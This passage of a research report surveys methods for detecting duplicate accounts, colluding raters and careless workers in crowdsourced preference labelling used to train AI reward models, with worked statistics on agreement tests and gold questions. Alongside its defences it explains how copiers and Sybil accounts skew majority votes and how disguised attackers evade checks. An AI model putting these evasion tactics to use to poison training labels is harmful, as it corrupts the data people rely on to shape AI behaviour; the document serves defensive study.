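| Logging in | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other detectors had caught only 175,000 of the 730,000 accounts that liked pages. The percentages in the last column don't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. They are also high partly because Facebook discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts, the size above which nearly every account in a group turned out to be malicious. Mugo, the Kenyan team leader, said Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts, and Facebook would have discarded a group that small.

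### Registrations, clicks and paid workers

SynchroTrap can detect fake accounts only after they act, whereas LinkedIn looked for them by how they signed up. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015), in *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, grouped accounts by registration date and internet address, and trained a model to judge each group as a whole from patterns in names, email addresses and similar details. One account with an ordinary name and an address like "mary4471" looks innocent, but thirty accounts look suspicious if they registered from one place on one day and all have four digits after a first name.

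In tests, the model scored a fake example above a genuine one 98% of the time, and 95% of the time on data from outside the original sample. After LinkedIn deployed it, the model found more than 250,000 fake accounts. The method is suited to catching an organiser who creates accounts in bulk, but it has much less evidence to use when a hundred hired workers each sign up at home with their own details.

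*You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) compared the order in which users clicked. An account created to send friend requests produces a different sequence of clicks from one whose owner looks at photographs. The researchers grouped similar sequences from 16,000 real and fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and could tell real accounts from fake ones with high accuracy. Cao and colleagues doubted that comparing everything a user does would work as well at Facebook, where a campaign of a few thousand accounts could go unnoticed among 600 million daily users.

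Hired workers are harder to recognise because they also use their accounts for ordinary things. *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) took 34,505 Weibo accounts from the public records of two Chinese job sites. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of them, or 16%. The rest fell between banned accounts and legitimate ones on measures such as how many of the people they followed followed them back.

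A year later, much the same team trained classifiers to recognise paid workers on Weibo. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reports accuracy of 95% to 99%, but the classifiers were highly vulnerable when workers changed their behaviour. Job site administrators could also undermine them by planting false examples in the training data.

A labelling company could run into the second problem without any sabotage. Suppose it trains a classifier on accounts it has suspended, and many of the account holders had only travelled abroad. The classifier would learn to flag travellers and appear accurate when the company tested it on more of its own suspensions.

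### How well social networks do now

These detectors date from 2013 to 2015, and fake likes are still easy to buy. The NATO centre whose prices the Cambridge researchers cite also tests whether social networks remove the fake engagement it buys. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) describes a test from August and September 2024, in which the centre spent €58 on engagement for 44 posts it had created from fake accounts. It received 11,725 likes, 8,233 views, 3,150 shares and 1,150 comments across six networks. Sellers delivered 93% of this within a day.

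Four weeks later, 86% of it was still there. The networks had removed an average of 15% of the accounts the researchers identified, down from 25% in 2021. X removed 50%, Facebook 25%, TikTok 3%, and YouTube and VKontakte 2% each. Reporting the accounts made little difference, since no network removed more than 6% of them in the next five days.

The two researchers suspect that the networks missed the campaign because it was so small. They ordered about 550 likes, views, shares and comments per post and used six sellers. The content was also non-political, so the networks may do better with large or political campaigns. But a labelling company needs to find small groups, because fifty accounts that would hardly matter on Facebook could supply a large share of the labels on a specialist project.

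The test also showed that removing an account does not necessarily remove its votes. X took down half of the accounts, but 62% of the fake activity stayed up. SynchroTrap's operators avoided this by cancelling the matched actions as well. A labelling company can do the same if it finds the group before it trains the model.

Detection researchers also have few confirmed cases to learn from, and those cases go out of date. *FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) gets around this by splitting each account's activity into several pretend accounts. Since these are known to belong to the same user, they can be used to train software to recognise what stays the same between them. Real accounts that are as similar to each other as the pretend ones may also have one owner.

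The method was better than earlier ones at finding bots on Twitter and sockpuppets (extra accounts that an editor runs in secret) on Wikipedia. On one Twitter dataset, it came within 1% of its best result with only 5% of the confirmed cases. A labelling company has plenty of work histories from its raters, and could start splitting them in the same way without any proven cases of fraud.

### One person, several accounts, on a paid work site

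Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these detectors on preference labels. The argument for using them there is by analogy, supported by a few studies of other paid online work.

In *Improving Reliability of Crowdsourced Results by Detecting Crowd Workers with Multiple Identities*, Gadiraju and Kawase (2017) looked for people who did the same paid job twice. They compared browser fingerprints, the combinations of settings and hardware details that can identify a browser. Across eight tasks, 6.18% of workers had repeated a task under another worker ID, and nearly 95% of these workers passed the gold questions.

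The second figure makes sense because a gold question tests whether someone can do the work and is paying attention, and a person who can answer it once can answer it again. But fingerprints miss anyone who changes computers and can wrongly match two strangers who own the same model of phone, so the true share of repeat workers could be higher or lower than 6.18%.

A later study, *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025), accidentally found far more duplicate accounts. The researchers ran two password experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2022, and in the first, many participants chose the same unusual passwords. The researchers looked up how common each password was in a database of 5.6 billion leaked passwords and calculated how likely it was that so many strangers would pick it. They concluded that 31 people were behind 193 of the 558 accounts (35%), including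 one person who seemed to have 57.

In the second experiment, the software gave each new participant a random four-digit PIN and stored it in the browser. A person who came back under another name in the same browser could get the same PIN. More than half of the 698 accounts shared a PIN with another account in their group.

Some of those matches must be coincidences. With 10,000 possible PINs and groups of 167 to 181 members, chance alone would give about 12 accounts the same PIN as someone else in their group. The paper gives the probability of a chance match as 0.00016, but that is the probability of one particular PIN coming up twice in the largest group. Chance still leaves more than 350 matching accounts unexplained. Some may belong to families who share a computer, which the stored PIN cannot distinguish from one person with two accounts.

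The gap between 6% and 35% shrinks when both figures are percentages of people. If each of the remaining accounts in the password experiment had its own owner, 31 of 396 people, or about 8%, had several accounts. The rest of the difference comes from a few people who each had many accounts.

Wang, Jui and Thorpe also checked whether software was running the accounts, and mostly it seemed not to be. The accounts that shared a password scrolled and searched differently, and some of their owners later forgot the password and mistyped it. Only one of the 31 people gave identical answers to the multiple-choice questions on every account, so a check for copied answers would have missed the other 30.

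### Signals that a labelling company could use

**Choice of target.** This check produced 806 of SynchroTrap's 1,156 campaigns, or 70%, but it fails where the labelling company assigns the items.

*A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar limit in another kind of paid work, in which people use their phones to take measurements such as Wi-Fi signal strength. One of its checks groups accounts that have done nearly the same tasks, but the paper recommends this check only where accounts' task lists vary widely. Some labelling sites let raters choose between projects. Accounts that always join the same ones might deserve a look, but honest raters with the same expertise, such as two chemists, might also choose the same projects.

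**Shared-device checks** carry over best. Both studies of paid work relied on them at least in part, and a labelling company that installs monitoring software can learn more about a computer than a website can. Phones can be even easier to recognise. Lin and colleagues identify them by tiny manufacturing flaws in their motion sensors. A device check finds one person using ten accounts on one laptop, but it would not link forty people working for the same boss on separate laptops. It can also mistake family members who share a device for one person, and a careful person can evade it.

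**Network address.** SynchroTrap's address check could run on a labelling site with little change except a threshold much lower than 200 accounts. The lower threshold would flag more honest people, because students on a campus and colleagues in an office also share addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest also comparing browser cookies, which would help to separate people on the same network.

A shared location can also be a sign of fraud but mislead researchers about what kind. In 2018, researchers found that many poor answers on Mechanical Turk came from the same locations, and suspected bots. Wang, Jui and Thorpe describe two follow-up studies by CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run online surveys, which found that the answers came from people who knew little about American culture and had probably connected through rented servers to appear to be in the United States.

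**Registration bursts.** LinkedIn's method would be useful against someone like Felix, who claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. He used other people's real names and documents, so patterns in names and emails might not expose him. But he filled in the registration forms himself, so a company could notice that ten applications came from the same device. A burst alone is weak evidence. A rush of Nigerian sign-ups followed TikTok guides to joining Outlier, and each could have come from a different person.

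Héder suggested a **change of location** as a sign that a bought account had changed hands. A labelling company can use this check better than a social network can, because it can compare the rater's location with an identity document and tax details as well as past logins. But some rented accounts would show no change. Felix disguised his location from the first step of registration, and Jonathan, who rented an Italian account, connected through an Italian address.

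The check works better when combined with others. An honest rater may fly to another country or buy a new laptop, but is much less likely to show a new country, a new laptop and a new typing rhythm on the same day. Wang, Jui and Thorpe propose grouping accounts by typing and mouse movements, but have not tested the method.

A change in an account's labels is poor evidence that a new person is using it. If working conditions shift preferences, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, a tired or hurried rater could be mistaken for someone else.

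The company also has to decide what to do after it flags an account. Facebook tested suspicious accounts with a puzzle or a text message, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught again, some of them after passing the test. A repeat face check would have the same weakness against rented accounts, because the owner is cooperating and can pass it again.

**Payout details.** Rating platforms can check where raters' earnings go, but Facebook can't do the same for likes because it doesn't pay people for them. Forty rater accounts that send their earnings to one bank account would be an obvious group, although a married couple might share an account too. None of these studies tested this check, and it would probably miss most rented accounts. If the owner collects the wages and then pays the worker, the name on the bank account still matches the name on the passport.

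Shared timing is weaker evidence of fraud among raters than among social media accounts. The groups on Instagram became active and inactive at the same times, which is suspicious when people can follow anyone at any time. Raters often start together for an innocent reason, such as a company opening a project at nine o'clock.

A more useful pattern may be accounts that never work at the same time, because a person running several accounts can operate only one at a time. Suppose two strangers each work four one-hour slots a day, chosen at random from the same twelve. They would share no slots on about 14% of days, and the chance of that happening ten days in a row is about three in a billion.

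Two real people may never overlap because of their schedules, such as a parent who works while the children are at school and a student who works at night. The company should therefore look for accounts with irregular hours that still never overlap, especially if one regularly stops a minute before another starts. A team with several workers would escape this check, but an account that is busy 22 hours a day would suggest that more than one person is using it.

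**Time per item** is the check most similar to the click sequences on Renren. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, recorded how paid workers moved through a task and used the traces to predict the quality of their work. This method finds careless people, but it is less useful for showing that two accounts have the same owner.

Response times could help show when someone has seen the same material before. Wang, Jui and Thorpe suggest a small visual puzzle where people find one character among many. Newcomers get faster over four to six rounds, while someone who has already practised under another name should be fast from the start. A labelling company could look for the same pattern in its entrance test. This too is only a proposal, and someone with good eyesight or a quick hand might be mistaken for a returning cheat.

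**Account history.** A good record can be poor evidence that a rater is careful. Work sites tend to trust workers with good records, much as social networks trust old accounts with many friends. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, accepted only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, yet several of the most productive workers labelled posts without reading them. The researchers blame employers who approve bad work because they fear hostile reviews from workers. Accounts with good records are also sold on Facebook, so a rater's history may belong to someone else.

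Shared devices and overlapping login patterns are the best places to begin, and a company would do well to require two independent signs before it treats accounts as linked. Even then, it would be looking for one person with several accounts, so a skilled worker who rents a single account and uses it from the start would trigger almost none of these checks.

### What the AI company never receives

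The labelling company holds nearly all of this evidence, from bank details to the time of every click. The AI company that buys the labels doesn't need any of it to train a reward model. The buyer may get an ID number for each rater and a time for each label, but labelling companies don't publish what data they give buyers.

There are decent reasons to share little account and timing data. Su Lab (2015), a research group that paid people to label medical texts, published a guide to finding cheats in its own data. Before sharing the data, the group removed the workers' IP addresses and locations and made the times less precise. This protected the workers, but it also kept others from repeating any check that needed those details.

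A supplier may also have a financial reason to keep quiet about duplicate raters if it has already billed its client for their work.

The division also means that neither side alone can detect a person who works for two suppliers that sell labels to the same AI company. Each supplier sees one account on one device and finds nothing wrong. The AI company receives labels from what look like two raters, without the device data that would connect them. The person's opinion then counts twice, though they may not be cheating, since many people take work from more than one site under their own name.

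Suppliers could solve part of this without revealing anyone's identity by attaching the same random code to all accounts that seem to belong to one person. The AI company could then count those accounts as one. Lin and colleagues do something similar with phone measurements. In their example, one person uses three accounts to report a false Wi-Fi signal of −50 decibels, which moves the estimate for that place from −84 to −56. Their method combines the readings from suspected duplicates and gives the group less weight rather than deleting the data, because the accounts may belong to different people.

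Two suppliers would have to produce matching codes to recognise the same person, so they would need to agree on what to compare and trust each other with the result. An AI company that can't arrange this has to look for duplicates in the labels, the only data it is sure to receive.

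## Can the labels themselves show that several accounts are one rater?

An AI company that receives only labels and rater IDs can still compare raters' answers. If the answers from two accounts match much more often than two strangers' answers would, one person may be running both accounts, or one rater may be copying the other.

Raters can save effort by sharing answers. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied people who rated products from 1 to 10 for a large e-commerce company. Some had formed groups in which one member rated the products and the others copied the scores, making small changes to hide the copying. Of the 123 raters, 36 later admitted taking part, but this rate isn't typical because the sample contained more copying than usual.

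The researchers describe this copying as "non-adversarial" because the groups wanted to avoid work and didn't care how any product scored. The copies still moved the average score by more than 5% for at least half of the 20 rating tasks, and by 18% in the worst case.

### How copies win the vote

When several raters label the same item, the simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote. *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with five raters, ten items and three possible labels. Each rater is right on six items, but raters 1, 2 and 3 all submitted the same answers.

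| | Labels on items 1 to 10 | Correct | Same as majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | A C A B B B A A B C | | |
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 | A C A B B B C C A A | 6 | 10 |
| Rater 4 | B B B A B B A A B C | 6 | 2 |
| Rater 5 | A C B A A A A A B C | 6 | 2 |
| Majority vote | A C A B B B C C A A | 6 | |
| Majority vote, copies counted once | A C B A B B A A B C | 8 | |

The three identical sets of answers form the majority in every vote, so a company that judged these raters by their agreement with the majority would consider the copiers perfect and the two independent raters very poor.

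Many projects use a more refined method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how reliable each rater is and gives reliable raters more weight. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, set out several versions. In the general one, each rater has a table of probabilities, such as the chance of answering B when the truth is A. Nobody knows the truth at the start, so the software takes a first guess, often the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

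1. It compares each rater's labels with the current best answers and estimates the rater's error rates.
2. It works out the best answers again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.

In the simplest version, with two possible labels, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41, so one rater with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%.

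This works well if raters make their mistakes independently. In the five-rater example, however, the software would start from the majority vote and score the copiers as right 100% of the time and raters 4 and 5 as right 20% of the time. Guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so the software would count a label chosen by rater 4 or 5 as evidence against that label, and the second round would repeat the mistakes of the first. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, note that most methods of this kind assume all the workers are honest.

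Weighting can even do worse than a plain majority vote. Chen and colleagues took real answers about whether pictures contained a duck and added simulated copiers. When copiers made up 20% of the crowd, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 76% to 72%, while the accuracy of a simplified Dawid–Skene method fell from 58% to 42%. With 50% copiers, both were right 32% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to remove a set of identical answers, recalculate the results, and see how much the raters' apparent accuracy changes. The software treats the answers as copies if it changes a lot and keeps them if it barely changes. This protects people who agree because they are right. In another of their examples, four of six independent workers correctly identify a hummingbird, and deleting three of those answers as duplicates would lose the correct result. In the duck data, the remedy brought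 the majority vote back to 76% with 50% copiers but made no difference with 70%.

Copied accounts can't outvote honest raters on items that get only one label. But if a company scores raters by how often they agree with others on overlap items, a large group of copied accounts could make honest raters look careless.

### Grouping raters by their answers

*Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents a defence that sorts workers into groups and then tests each group. The defence is meant for questions with one correct answer.

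The software begins by comparing every pair of workers who have answered some of the same questions:

similarity = R × (same answers − different answers) / n

Here n is the number of questions both workers answered, and R = 2/(1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1. R keeps two workers from scoring as very similar when they share only a few questions. It is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten. Two workers who agree on nine of ten shared questions therefore have a similarity of 0.86 × 0.8, or 0.69.

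Next, the software puts each worker in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are most similar on average. It stops when no two groups are clearly more alike than an honest worker and a Sybil account would be.

Using an average helps keep honest and fake workers in separate groups. Facebook's SynchroTrap instead let an account join a group if it resembled just one member. When Yuan and colleagues adapted that method to crowdsourced answers, it put all the workers, honest and fake, into a single group on two of their three datasets. A worker who had answered only a few questions could link honest and fake workers by chance.

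The software then spreads about ten gold questions among the workers. A group passes a gold question if more of its members get it right than wrong. The software labels a group as Sybil if it passes too few of them, typically less than 70%. Because the software pools the group's answers, each worker needs to see only a few gold questions. It doesn't classify anyone who has answered fewer than five questions of any kind.

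A separate, quick method groups workers who join while a job is running. For each question the newcomer answers, a group gains a point if more of its members gave the newcomer's answer than a different one, and loses a point if fewer did. After at least five questions, the newcomer joins the group with the most points, or starts a new group if every total is below zero.

In a simulation with 100 workers, 60% of them Sybil accounts, and two options per question, the software found 83% of the Sybils, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were Sybils. Removing the flagged accounts raised the share of correct results from 51% to 85%. The software did worse when Sybils were rare, because few of them received the same questions.

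Yuan and colleagues also found a real case on ChinaCrowds, a Chinese crowdsourcing site. Their software flagged seven workers on a task with two options, and six of them had the same bank account. The seventh was apparently honest. This is only one small job, but the shared bank account is good independent evidence that the software had found a real group from the workers' answers.

The gold questions would be the weak point in preference work. Yuan and colleagues assume that Sybil accounts give more or less random answers, so groups of them fail the gold questions. A careful person with ten accounts would pass on all ten, like most of the repeat workers in the browser-fingerprint study. The software probably couldn't distinguish those accounts from other careful raters' accounts, since careful people give similar answers.

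### Copying only some of the time

People who share answers are harder to detect if they share only some of them. Yue Wang's thesis, *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing*, considers an attacker whose accounts share random labels but use various strategies to avoid being caught. Wang's defence disguises the gold questions and reduces the influence of suspected Sybils and poor workers. According to *RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024), this method scores each worker for Sybil-like behaviour and uses the scores to decide who gets gold questions. Yuan and colleagues' method only labels each worker as Sybil or normal.

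Jin and colleagues add the worker's past approval rate. Their method is less likely to give a high weight to someone with a poor record, and it treats a perfect record on five tasks as weaker evidence than a perfect record on 1,000. It was more accurate than earlier methods in their tests with Sybil accounts. On a rating site, though, a rater may have bought the account along with its record.

An attacker can also build a good reputation on items whose result they can't change. *Truth Discovery Against Disguised Attack Mechanism in Crowdsourcing* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes malicious workers who agree with everyone else on those items and coordinate only where they can overturn the result. Their overall agreement with one another may then look normal. A company would have a better chance of noticing them if it also compared raters on close calls alone, where a small group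 does the most harm.

Song and colleagues estimate how often each pair of workers colludes, so a worker can copy from one person on Monday and another on Tuesday. In their model, two workers who collude on a task always give the same label, which leads to:

share of items on which they agree = h + (1 − h) × q

Here h is the share of items on which a pair colludes, and q is how often the two would agree if they worked independently. If q is 70% and a pair agrees on 85% of items, then h is 50%. Most pairs don't collude, so the method includes a penalty that pushes h towards zero unless there is good evidence for a higher value.

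### A test for two accounts

The simplest test is to count agreements. Suppose that two honest raters agree on 70% of items and that a pair of accounts has 50 overlap items in common. The pair should agree on about 35. The probability of reaching 47 or more by chance is

Σ C(50, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 47 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items they agree on. The answer is about 0.00003, or one in 31,000.

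If the company already suspected two accounts, agreement on 47 of 50 shared items would be strong evidence that their answers were linked. It is much weaker evidence if the company found the accounts by comparing every pair of raters. 10,000 raters form about 50 million pairs. If every pair shared 50 items, about 1,600 honest pairs would agree on at least 47 by chance. If those pairs were spread randomly among the raters, more than a quarter of all raters would be in at least one of them.

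The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false match at 5% across 50 million pairs, a pair can be flagged only if the probability of its agreement arising by chance is no more than one in a billion. Fifty shared items are too few, because even perfect agreement has a chance probability of one in 56 million. With 100 shared items, the pair would need to agree on at least 95.

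Testing in two rounds is cheaper. The company could apply the 47-out-of-50 rule first, then give 50 new overlap items only to the pairs that met it. It could expect only about 0.05 of the 1,600 honest pairs to reach 47 again.

A high threshold also misses many copiers. Someone who copies every label but changes one in ten would reach 47 out of 50 only 25% of the time. Someone who copies half the labels and chooses the rest independently would reach it about 5% of the time.

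The test must also allow for easy items. If one answer is in the wrong language, nearly everyone will choose the other. Two raters whose 50 shared items are mostly like this might honestly agree on 90% of them, and would then have a 25% chance of reaching 47. The company should therefore estimate from other raters how often two people agree on each item, and compare the pair's total with the sum:

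z = (agreements − Σqᵢ) / √(Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the usual rate of agreement on item i, and z is how many standard deviations the pair's number of agreements is above the expected number. If a pair agrees on 47 of 50 items, z is 3.7 when each qᵢ is 70%, but only 0.9 when each is 90%.

### Why shared mistakes are stronger evidence

Teachers who suspect copying look for shared wrong answers, because two students who both know the material will give the same right answers anyway. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a calculation. In its example, five workers name the employers of five researchers. Only the first worker gets all five right, but two others copy from a worker who has made three mistakes, so those wrong answers get the most votes.

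Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time, questions have two options, and a copier copies 80% of answers and works out the rest. Two independent workers both get a question right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If one copies the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.768. A shared correct answer is therefore 1.2 times as likely with copying as without it.

Two independent workers are both wrong 4% of the time, compared with 16.8% if one is copying the other. A shared mistake is therefore 4.2 times as likely when one copies. Ten shared correct answers multiply the odds of copying by about six, while ten shared mistakes multiply them by about 1.7 million.

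Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying when there are several ways to be wrong. With five options and equally tempting wrong answers, the same wrong answer is 16.2 times as likely with copying as without it. Choosing between two chatbot answers leaves only one way to be wrong, so each match is weaker evidence.

Some wrong answers are popular, though. If most raters fall for a fluent explanation with a hidden error, it isn't unusual for two of them to make the same mistake. The popularity of a shared choice is a better guide to copying than whether the choice is correct, and it also works for preferences. If a share m of raters would choose an answer, and a copier copies a share r of items, a match on that answer multiplies the odds of copying by r/m + 1 − r. The table uses r = 0.8.

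| Share of raters who choose the answer | Effect of a match on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| 90% | × 1.1 |
| 50% | × 1.8 |
| 20% | × 4.2 |
| 5% | × 16.2 |

Each disagreement multiplies the odds that two accounts are one rater by 0.2, whichever answers the accounts chose. These figures assume that once the company knows how popular each answer is, one honest rater's choice doesn't help predict another's, but this assumption is often false for preferences.

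### When there is no right answer

Suppose half of a project's 10,000 raters like long answers, half like short ones, and each rater chooses the kind they like 90% of the time. The overlap items all pair a long answer with a short one. The company sees that labels split evenly and that two randomly chosen raters agree half the time, so it assumes 46 agreements out of 50 would almost never happen by chance. It expects about 0.01 false matches among all 50 million pairs.

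But two people with the same taste agree on 82% of these items, and have a 4% chance of agreeing on at least 46. About 25 million pairs have the same taste, so the company would flag about a million honest pairs. Real tastes don't divide people this neatly, but even much weaker shared tastes would ruin a test that allows for one false match in a billion. Testing again wouldn't help, because the same people would agree again.

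KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had to account for taste because their raters were giving opinions of products. They subtracted each product's average score from every rating and compared the differences. Two raters who both give a phone 3 out of 10 have something unusual in common if almost everybody else gives it 9, whereas a shared 9 would reveal nothing. The software flagged two raters if their patterns of differences from the average had a similarity above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

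This method found about 95% of known copiers. One in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to copying, although some may have been lying. The researchers acknowledge that it could wrongly flag people with very similar preferences, but argue that strangers are unlikely to agree about many very different products.

They also tested the method on simulated raters, where it did even better, making no mistakes with 1,000 raters and 1,000 tasks. However, each simulated honest rater's score on one task was unrelated to their scores on the others. These raters had no lasting tastes, so the simulation could not show how often the method would flag two people who both like short answers as one rater.

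The argument about different products is also harder to apply to chatbots. A rater who likes short answers can favor them on cookery, tax and poetry alike, so varying the subject isn't enough. The items must also vary in how the two answers differ. One answer could be longer in some pairs and more formal or more cautious in others, and the style that raters prefer should not always appear with the same other features.

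A company could also estimate each rater's tastes from their other labels, predict how often two people with those tastes would agree, and count only agreement above that rate as evidence that they are the same person. This might work well for tastes that are easy to measure, such as preferred answer length, but it would miss others, such as a shared sense of humour. Two raters may also agree because they both asked the same chatbot, in which case their labels are fake but still come from two people.

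### Planning the overlap items

Unless a company plans from the start for raters to label some of the same items, it will usually have almost nothing to compare when it suspects fraud. Suppose 10,000 raters label a million items, with three raters per item. Each rater gives 300 labels, but an average pair shares only 0.06 items. If each item has one rater, as in HH-RLHF, no pair shares any.

The kind of overlap item matters as much as the number. The most useful ones for finding copies are close calls that give raters little reason to prefer either answer, such as two answers with the same content and slightly different wording. Honest raters would agree on these about half the time. The table shows how many agreements a pair of accounts would need to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and how often that standard would catch a copier who changes one label in ten.

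| Items shared by the pair | How often honest raters agree | Agreements needed | Copiers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary items | 70% | More than 50, so impossible | None |
| 100 ordinary items | 70% | 95 | 6% |
| 200 ordinary items | 70% | 177 | 80% |
| 50 close calls | 50% | 46 | 43% |
| 100 close calls | 50% | 80 | 99.9% |

A hundred close calls therefore work better than 200 ordinary items, but they would still catch only about 15% of people who copy half the time. They also cost money and are of little use for training a reward model, since neither answer is really better. In the project above, giving the same 100 items to all 10,000 raters would add a million labels to the three million the company was already buying.

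The software should randomize which answer goes on the left separately for each rater, and record the order. Otherwise, two bored people who always click the left-hand answer would agree every time and look like one person. With separate shuffling, they would agree only about half the time, and the recorded order would show that both always click left.

The company also needs to disguise the overlap items to some degree. Someone with 40 accounts would notice if the same strange pair of answers appeared on all of them, and could deliberately vary the choices. The company could reword the prompts a little or spread the items over several weeks. Rewording makes the comparison less exact if it changes honest raters' choices.

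Labels are much better for testing suspected pairs of accounts than for finding them, so the cheapest approach is to use the account checks to decide which accounts to compare. Suppose the labelling company has 1,000 pairs of accounts that share a device or never work at the same time. It could send each pair 50 ordinary overlap items and look for at least 47 agreements. If all 1,000 pairs were honest and agreed at the usual 70% rate, it would expect only 0.03 false matches, compared with 1,600 when it searched everyone.

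The AI company can't choose pairs this way without account data, but it could ask its supplier to run the test. Two suppliers could also send the same overlap items to their raters and give the AI company the results. That might reveal one person working for both without either supplier sharing bank details or device records, but the company would again have to search a very large number of pairs.

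Even a clear match between two accounts' labels does not establish that one person runs both. Chen and colleagues list three kinds of collusion that produce repeated answers: people working out an answer together, people copying from someone else, and one person using several accounts. The labels may look the same in all three cases. If one person runs two accounts that never receive the same item, the accounts have no shared answers to compare.

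The company can repair some of the damage without knowing which kind of group it has found. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues averaged the ratings within each suspected group and counted the group as one rater. In their real data, this cut the largest error in a task's average score from 18% to less than 3%. A company training a reward model could similarly give each of five linked labels on an item one-fifth of the usual weight.

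## How are raters caught who work alone, carelessly or with a chatbot?

Detectors of upvote campaigns look for accounts that act together. They miss a bored rater who works alone on a single account and clicks at random or copies a chatbot's choice, because that rater has no partner whose labels could match.

Clients who bought likes could require a code from the page as proof that a worker had visited it, but no code can prove that a rater thought about the two answers being compared.

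### Why good gold questions are hard to write

Gold questions are the nearest thing an AI company has to the clients' code. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two requirements for gold questions in preference data. Nearly every careful reader should choose the same answer, and the question should look like the items around it.

The paper's examples of unsuitable items include two short histories of the bed. Both run from the simple platforms of ancient times to modern adjustable beds, and a careful reader could prefer either. If opinion split evenly, a company that used this pair as a test would fail half of its careful raters and pass half of those who chose at random.

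A gold question needs a clearly correct answer and must look like the other questions, but these requirements conflict when the work is about taste. To write a gold question about condolence letters, a company could pair a kind letter with a rude one. Every attentive rater would choose the kind letter, but so would somebody who read only the first line. The pair would also stand out among hundreds of comparisons between two kind letters. A pair that resembled the others would rarely have a clearly correct answer.

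The paper proposes finding suitable items with an existing reward model. If the model predicts that a share P of people would choose the first answer, its certainty is 2 × |P − ½|. A prediction of 73% gives 0.46, and one of 99% gives 0.98. The company takes the items with the highest certainty and has experts discard the bad ones. The researchers tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of the items.

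That is encouraging, although the labels in one of the six datasets came from GPT-4 rather than people. Any bias in the reward model also carries over into the gold questions. If a block of fake raters had trained the model to favour long answers, an honest preference for a short answer might count as a mistake on some gold questions, unless the experts noticed.

The researchers then tested gold questions on 90 raters, who each chose the safer of two answers nine times. Two of the nine items were gold questions. Half of the raters saw gold questions that looked like the other items, while the rest saw gold questions with an added one-sentence instruction to select a particular answer.

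Raters who got both of the ordinary-looking gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven items, compared with 81.1% for raters who missed at least one. When the gold questions included the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, but the difference is small for two groups of 45 people, and a single mistake changes a rater's accuracy by 14 points. The seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about matters of taste.

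Two gold questions are too few for a real project, since someone tossing a coin gets both right a quarter of the time. The paper recommends a few tens to a hundred. Suppose a rater reads 70% of the items, always gets the gold questions among them right, and tosses a coin for the rest. This rater has a 54% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10 gold questions right. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 45, the chance of passing falls to 22%.

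A large set of gold questions is expensive to write, so companies are tempted to reuse a small one. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that workers who cooperate can recognise the reused questions.

### Asking the same rater twice

A company can avoid the search for certain answers by having an expert label some of the rater's items and counting how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues work out why this is inefficient for preferences. If η is the share of items to which a rater pays attention, their coin-toss model of careless work gives:

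chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + cη)/2

Here c measures how strongly the preferences of attentive raters and the expert align. If an attentive rater and the expert each have a 73% chance of choosing draft A of the condolence letter, c is 4 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.21. A rater who reads everything then agrees with the expert 60.6% of the time, and one who reads half of the items agrees 55.3% of the time. The expert would have to label about 940 items to tell these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

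Checking raters can be somewhat easier on real preference data. Liu and colleagues calculated the fewest checks per rater that even the best possible test would need on four datasets. For three of them, the minimum was between 100 and 500. The fourth contained mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer. A company that could afford hundreds of expert labels for every rater could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

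Liu and colleagues propose giving some items to the same rater twice. An attentive rater might still change their mind, and the model sets the chance of this at δ/2:

chance of giving the same label twice = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

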